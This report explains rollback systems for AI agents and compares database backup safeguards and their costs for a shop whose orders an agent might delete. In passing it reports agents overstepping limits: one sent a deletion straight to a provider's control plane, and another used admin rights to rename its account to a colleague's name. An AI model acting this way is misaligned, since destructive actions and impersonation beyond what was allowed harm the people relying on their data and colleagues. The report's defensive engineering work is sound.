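### Planarian

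*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that combines compensating actions with snapshots of the sandbox. To create a restore point, called a *statepoint*, the runtime waits for running requests to finish, freezes the sandbox, saves its files and the memory of its running programs, and records how many remote requests the agent has made. To roll back, it undoes the later remote requests in reverse order and then restores the sandbox.

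Database requests pass through a proxy, a program between the agent and the database. The proxy turns each SQL statement into three:

1. Copy the rows that the statement is about to change.
2. Run the statement.
3. Record the keys of the rows it affected.

The three run as a single transaction, so the database can't delete rows without also saving them. During a rollback, Planarian restores deleted or changed rows and removes rows the agent added. It rejects in advance any request it can't make reversible.

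Before running the shop's `DELETE FROM orders`, Planarian would copy all ten million orders. That would be slow and take up a lot of space, but the orders would still exist after the commit, unlike with PostgreSQL's standard settings.

Guo and colleagues measured how much Planarian slows an agent by recording the agent's requests in 50 PostgreSQL tasks and replaying them with and without Planarian. Database requests took 1.3 times as long with Planarian, but the total time rose by only 3 percent because the agent spent most of it waiting for the language model. Planarian added 1 to 3 percent on system administration and software tasks without a remote database.

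The 50 tasks show that this kind of undo has acceptable overhead, but not how many real mistakes it would repair. The paper also reports improvements in task quality of "up to 15×", but that figure comes from scores in a Mario game, where the agent could return to an earlier position after losing.

The prototype handles only SQL, and it assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent works with. That assumption fails in a live shop, where customers' orders keep changing the stock. Suppose an agent wrongly changes a product's stock from 10 to 8, and a customer then buys one, which leaves 7. Planarian would restore the old value of 10, but the right number is 9.

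The proxy also can't undo requests that bypass it. PocketOS's agent sent its deletion straight to Railway's control plane. To prevent that, the sandbox would have to block every route to the internet except the proxy. Planarian appears to store the old rows in the same database as the new ones, so deleting the database's volume would destroy both.

### AgentRewind

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is designed to help agents finish long tasks by letting them decide when to go back to an earlier point. Each time the model makes a decision, the system saves a checkpoint of the agent's context (the conversation and results that the model reads) and the files in its working folder. An agent that gets stuck picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context, adds the note, and the agent tries again.

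The team tested this on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements that the agent had to meet together. The agent could submit its work repeatedly, and after each failed attempt it learned the first requirement it had missed. With GPT-5.4, it completed 62.2 percent of the assignments without AgentRewind and 87.8 percent with it. The team also continued 50 stuck runs with and without AgentRewind, and the agents recovered in 30 percent of cases with it and 8 percent without it.

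In one task, an agent had to repair software for astronomical images, using six deliberately damaged files as test material. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid images. Without rewind, the agent created new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals and it failed. With rewind, it got the original files back, kept the repairs it had already made and completed the task.

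The researchers also switched off parts of the system one at a time:

| What AgentRewind restores or adds | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| Files, context and note | 87.8% |
| Files and note | 65.9% |
| No rewind | 62.2% |
| Files and context | 51.2% |
| Context and note | 43.9% |

The last row is the most relevant to copies outside the sandbox. When AgentRewind rewound the agent's context but not the files, the agent did considerably worse than with no rewind. The files no longer matched its context. A rewind would create a similar mismatch with an outside database, since the agent's changes would still be there. The experiment didn't test this, because AgentRewind restores only the working folder. Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests or calls to external services.

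The benchmark also made the assignments easier than ordinary work by flagging any missed requirement after each submission. Someone who gives an agent ordinary work may not notice a deletion for hours.

### Undoing one change and keeping the next

Returning to a checkpoint also removes valid work done since then, as a full database rollback does. *Selective undo* reverses one change and keeps the later ones.

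Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EvoUndo* on agents that modify their own setup while running, for example by adding tools or changing settings. For each change, a language model also writes a short program to undo it. EvoUndo tests that program from many different starting states before accepting the change.

In 600 tasks, the model made 478 useful changes to its setup, and the undo programs for 197 of them (41 percent) failed these trials. The model repaired 180 of those programs within four attempts, but only after the researchers gave it a larger set of undo operations, including some for files and ordered lists.

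In a separate test, each of 300 tasks involved making one change, then a second, valid one, and then trying to undo only the first. For example, if the first change raised a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds and the second added a calendar tool, a successful undo would set the limit back to 30 seconds and keep the calendar tool.

| Method | Changes to separate parts | Changes to the same part |
|---|---|---|
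| Restore a snapshot of everything | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only what the first change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run EvoUndo's undo program | 243 of 300 (81%) | 131 of 300 (44%) |

The zeros follow from the test's design, because a full snapshot always erases the second change and the researchers counted that as a failure. The middle row is more surprising, because this simple method beat EvoUndo in both columns without using a language model. EvoUndo didn't succeed on any task where the simple method failed. Sah and colleagues suggest that EvoUndo could be useful where a program can't save and restore the old state directly, but they haven't shown this.

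Both selective methods did much worse when the two changes affected the same part. For example, if both changes add an entry to the same list, restoring the old list removes both entries.

These percentages apply to an agent's own settings, tools and files, which the test kept in memory. The test included no live database or outside service, and the two changes always came one after the other. Undoing changes would probably be harder in an orders table that many customers and programs write to at once.

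### What has already left the sandbox

Restoring an agent doesn't take back what it has already sent to other services. Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit leaves it to developers to restore outside systems.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint would have removed its mistaken belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would have kept its new name.

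The same study examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, even a perfect restore would have left the cause of the failure in place, because the agents would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. The AI model Claude classified the runs, and most of them involved answering research questions, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an undo would fail after a deletion.

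Guo and colleagues conclude that Planarian lets users recover from an agent's mistakes with little overhead. This is reasonable for a database that only the agent changes, through a proxy it can't avoid. The shop's orders database meets neither condition, so it would still need a backup that the agent can't delete.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It found that these works concentrate more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling or recovering it, and it calls rollback, the ability to undo changes, "the rarest capability". The survey doesn't claim to be exhaustive, and commercial products may offer more than the research literature does.

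A restore can also cause new damage outside the sandbox, because the agent may no longer remember what it has done. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that restored agents repeated a completed outside action in all 10 trials, while agents without a restore never did. As after a database restore, an operator should first check the outside services' records, then tell the agent which actions have already gone through.

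## Which safeguard works against which mistake?

An agent's own undo function can rarely restore a company's database, so the company depends on copies it set up before the mistake. Which copy helps depends on what the agent did and how soon somebody noticed.

The table below assumes every safeguard was working before the mistake, with daily snapshots and an eight-hour delay on the delayed replica. The *immutable* backup in the last column is kept in write-once storage under a separate account. "Yes" means the safeguard still has a copy without the mistake.

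| Mistake | Live replica | Snapshot | Point-in-time recovery | Delayed replica | Soft delete | Independent immutable backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows deleted, noticed within minutes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the program hides rows instead of deleting them | Yes |
| Rows deleted, noticed after weeks | No | If one from before the mistake still exists | If the log and a base backup go back that far | No | If the program hides rows and the grace period is long enough | If it goes back that far |
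| Table dropped | If it uses logical replication | Yes | Yes | If someone pauses replay within eight hours | If the database keeps dropped tables for a while | Yes |
| Volume or instance deleted | If it is a separate object that the request didn't cover | If it outlives the volume | If the base backup and log outlive the volume | If it is a separate object that the request didn't cover | If the provider gives this kind of request a grace period | Yes |
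| Account destroyed | If it is in another account | If a copy is in another account | If the base backup and log are in another account | If it is in another account | If the provider can reopen the account | Yes |
| Bad configuration sent to all regions | No | If it includes the settings | If the settings are in the database | If the settings are in the database and someone pauses replay in time | No | If it includes the settings |
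| Synced folder deleted | No | If the computer takes snapshots of its disk | If the service can roll back the folder | If another device stays offline | If someone notices in time, usually within 30 days | Yes |

A live replica helps mainly when the mistake removes a server or an account, because the change log doesn't carry such deletions.

The independent backup helps in every row, but restoring from it loses all work since the last copy, and it has to be separate from the system it protects. Google Cloud stores the standard backups of Cloud SQL, its managed database service, in the same project as the database. "Enhanced" backups go to a separate vault, and a database can use only one of the two options at a time.

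When a deletion goes unnoticed for weeks, recovery depends on how long each kind of copy is kept. According to GitLab's *Back up and restore large reference architectures*, Cloud SQL can keep daily backups for up to a year but keeps the change log for only seven days by default. Three weeks after a mistake, an operator could therefore restore the last daily backup made before it but couldn't restore to an exact minute.

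The same guide describes a daily job that copies stored files to a second bucket and never removes anything there. GitLab treats the leftover copies of deleted files as wasted space, but they serve as the backup after a mistaken deletion. A similar job would protect a synced folder from mistaken deletions, although it could overwrite a good file with a garbled one unless the second bucket keeps old versions.

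None of the six safeguards is as useful against bad configuration as a staged rollout and a quick revert.

### One deletion, three recoveries

Suppose the shop's database is 500 gigabytes. The shop takes a snapshot at 02:00 every night and archives its change log. An agent deletes the orders at 22:00, and somebody notices at midnight. The network transfers 200 megabytes a second, and the server replays the log ten times as fast as the changes were originally made.

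- **Snapshot:** Copying 500 gigabytes takes 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes. The orders are back as they were at 02:00, so the shop loses 20 hours of work.
- **Point-in-time recovery:** The operator copies the same snapshot and then replays 20 hours of log, which takes two hours. The total is 2 hours and 42 minutes, and the shop loses nothing from before the mistake.
- **Delayed replica:** At midnight it holds the data as of 16:00. Replaying the six hours up to the deletion takes 36 minutes, and again nothing from before the mistake is lost.

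All three leave the two hours of work after 22:00 to merge. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Method | Rows deleted, noticed at midnight | Rows deleted, noticed at 07:00 | Instance deleted, noticed at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 42 min, loses 20 h | The same, from the older snapshot | The same, if the snapshot outlived the instance |
| Point-in-time recovery | 2 h 42 min, loses nothing | The same, from the older snapshot | 2 h 42 min, loses any log not yet archived, if the archive outlived the instance |
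| Delayed replica | 36 min, loses nothing | Can't help | 36 min, loses any log it hadn't received, if it is a separate instance |
| Later work to merge | 2 h | 9 h | None |

If nobody notices the deletion until 07:00, it is too late to use the delayed replica, which applied the deletion at 06:00. The newest snapshot, taken at 02:00 that morning, also contains the empty table, so the operator needs the snapshot from the night before. An operator who keeps only the newest snapshot cannot recover the table, even with the archived log.

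Deleting the whole instance closes the shop at 22:00, so there is no later work to merge, but the shop is down for the two hours until midnight. An ordinary replica is better than any of the three in this case, provided the deletion request didn't include it, because it can take over within moments with nearly all the data.

The transfer speed in this example is realistic. GitLab could fetch its base backup at about 111 megabytes a second in 2018. GitLab's *PostgreSQL Backups* gives 1.5 to 2 tebibytes an hour for the company's newer backup tool, which is more than twice the speed assumed here.

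The replay speed is less certain. In its 2018 recovery, GitLab replayed 110 gigabytes of log an hour, which may have been nearly ten times as fast as the log was originally written. By 2020 its database wrote 1.5 to 2 tebibytes of log each working day. At the 2018 rate, replay would have run only 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as the original writing, though newer hardware may have been quicker. If replay ran at 1.5 times the original speed, the shop's point-in-time recovery would take about 14 hours, and recovery from its delayed replica would take about four.

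### Weighing outlays against penalties

Keeton, Santos and colleagues (2004), in *Designing for disasters*, described a program that chooses a company's data protection by cost. Companies usually start by setting targets for the recovery point and recovery time. The program instead asks what an hour of lost updates and an hour of outage would cost, and then finds the design with the lowest total:

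yearly cost = outlays + failures per year × (hours of updates lost × loss penalty + hours of outage × outage penalty)

Outlays cover equipment, network links and facilities. The program can choose tape backup or one of several kinds of mirroring, and either switch to a second site or rebuild the data. It can also buy spare equipment. For five kinds of data it made these choices:

| Data | Penalty per hour of lost updates | Penalty per hour of outage | Chosen design | Yearly cost |
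|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student accounts | $500 | $500 | Tape backup every 12 hours, no spare equipment | $301,000 |
| Company documents | $500,000 | $500 | Asynchronous mirror, rebuild after a failure | $426,000 |
| Online retailer's web server | $500 | $500,000 | Mirror updated in batches, with failover | $506,000 |
| Consumer bank | $50 million | $50,000 | Synchronous mirror with failover | $562,000 |
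| Central bank | $50 million | $5 million | Synchronous mirror with failover | $603,000 |

Penalties made up at most 17 percent of the total in these examples. For the student accounts, the worst case was 36 hours of lost updates and 42 hours of outage, or $39,000 at $500 an hour. The calculations assume that a disaster destroys the main site once a year, which is far too often, but a reader can adjust for this because halving the failure rate has the same effect as halving both penalties.

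User error gets little attention. Keeton and colleagues count it as a form of data corruption and say that designers can treat corruption like the loss of the primary copy. That works for tape, since an operator can load yesterday's data in either case, but not for mirrors. Their model assigns a synchronous mirror zero hours of lost updates, even though a mistaken DELETE would delete the data from both copies.

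The central bank in the table would then have nothing to restore, because the program had to pick exactly one protection method. It couldn't choose the safer combination described in the paper's introduction, which uses mirroring against site failures, snapshots against user errors, and tape against software errors.

The researchers also made a design mistake in an early version of the program, when they bought only enough network capacity to send updates to the mirror. Restoring all the data over those links took so long that they added a tape library at the main site. A team that sizes its backup system for the nightly copy can make the same mistake, because a restore moves the whole database at once.

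### What the copies cost

The list prices in Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL* start at $0.0413 an hour for each virtual processor and $0.007 an hour for each gigabyte of memory. Solid-state storage costs $0.17 per gigabyte a month. For the shop's 500 gigabytes, with four processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and 25 gigabytes of changed data a day, this gives:

| Item | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| The database itself | $287 |
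| A second server of the same size, as a live or delayed replica | $287 |
| Seven daily backups | $52 |
| Seven days of change log | Free |
| Thirty daily backups in a vault | About $65 |

The figure for daily backups uses a price of about $0.08 per gigabyte from Bytebase and assumes that each backup after the first stores only what changed. The vault figure is rougher. It combines the $0.02 management fee for virtual machines in Google Cloud's *Backup and DR Service pricing* with a storage price of $0.045 reported by Eon, which sells backup software. Managed databases may have a different fee.

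The shop can also use Keeton and colleagues' formula to decide whether to pay for a delayed replica. Suppose an hour of lost work and an hour of outage each cost $1,000, and an agent deletes the orders once every two years, under the conditions of the worked example. This calculation leaves out the two hours before anyone notices the deletion, because they cost the same with every method.

| Protection | Outlays per year | Expected penalties per year | Total |
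|---|---|---|---|
| Daily snapshots | $620 | $10,350 | $10,970 |
| Daily snapshots and archived log | $620 | $1,350 | $1,970 |
| The same plus a delayed replica | $4,070 | $300 | $4,370 |

Archiving the log removes most of the expected cost at no extra charge. The delayed replica shortens each recovery by about two hours, but it is worth its price only if an hour of outage costs more than about $3,300.

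A cheaper alternative is to take base backups every six hours. The newest backup would date from 20:00, and point-in-time recovery would take 54 minutes. The replica would save only 18 minutes compared with this, so an hour of outage would have to cost about $23,000 to justify the replica.

These thresholds depend heavily on how often agents make mistakes, which nobody knows. With six such deletions a year, the first threshold would fall below $300.

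### What a small team should do first

For a small team with one database, a sensible order is:

1. Turn on automatic backups, log archiving and deletion protection.
2. Restore a backup and time it, then repeat this every month.
3. Keep a copy in a separate account or vault.
4. Make the shop's own programs hide records before deleting them.
5. Add a live replica if an outage caused by failed hardware would cost more than the second server.

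If the agent can find credentials that delete databases, step 3 should come before step 2, because a tested backup is no use once the agent has deleted it.

Each step also has drawbacks. Automatic backups are cheap but easy to turn off. AWS's *Demystifying Amazon RDS backup storage costs* warns that setting the retention period to zero deletes all of a database's existing automated backups. It also advises customers to keep the period as short as their recovery targets allow. An agent that shortens the period on this advice could delete the only good copy, as it could with Neon's history window.

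The saving may be small, too. AWS doesn't charge for backups until they exceed the total size of the customer's databases in a region. In its example, seven days of backups for a database with 1,000 gigabytes of disk space exceed that limit by 50 gigabytes, which costs about $5 a month at the quoted Singapore price. By the same formula, 35 days of backups would cost about $138 a month.

The main expense of a restore test is staff time. At Google's prices, running a test server for the shop for four hours costs less than two dollars. But the test creates another full copy of the customers' data, which somebody has to protect and delete.

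A separate account means more logins to manage, and locked backups conflict with customers' requests to delete their data. Hiding records makes programs more complicated, because a query that doesn't check the deletion marker will show deleted orders as current. Hidden records also take up space, and according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*, soft-deleted files cost as much to store as live ones.

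Live replicas are affordable even for small databases. DigitalOcean's *PostgreSQL Pricing* lists standbys that can take over automatically, starting at $30 a month. But a team that buys one before setting up backups is paying for the safeguard that fails against the most mistakes in the table.

### What changes for a large team

A large team needs the same backups, tests and separate copies, but recovery time matters more because a bigger database takes longer to copy. GitLab's database had reached about 14 tebibytes by September 2021, so fetching a base backup would have taken seven to nine hours at the speeds GitLab reports. A delayed replica avoids that wait, so it is much more attractive to a large team than to the shop with the 500-gigabyte database.

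If many customers share each database, as at Atlassian, soft delete should still take priority over the delayed replica, because it lets engineers restore one customer's records without having to extract them from everyone else's. Staged rollouts for configuration changes should also take priority over the replica, since a copy of the data can't prevent a worldwide outage.

GitLab's automated tests restore its production database backup twice a day. One test runs after the daily backup finishes and checks the new copy. The other starts just after midnight, as the next backup begins, so it has to replay a day's log and would reveal a gap in it. GitLab also restores a randomly chosen disk of customers' code every hour and practices disaster recovery every quarter.

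But automated tests don't keep the written instructions current. GitLab's restore guide still gives steps for the older backup tool, with a reminder to update the guide.

The main argument against a delayed replica at this size is complexity. According to GitLab's *Deleted Project Restoration*, the company now has three delayed database clusters, and a restore usually requires stopping all three at the same moment. During an incident in March 2026, its engineers accidentally promoted one cluster by running `pg_wal_replay_resume()` after it had reached its recovery target, and had to rebuild it.

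Even with delayed replicas, GitLab tells its staff to expect four to six days of work to restore one deleted project, with no guarantee of full recovery. It refuses most requests to restore deleted projects unless its own actions caused the loss.

GitLab rebuilt the promoted cluster from a disk snapshot taken before the deletion and replayed the log from there. According to its instructions, this can be faster than using the live delayed replica when the recovery target is many hours back. A large team that already takes frequent snapshots should measure how long this method takes before paying for a delayed replica.
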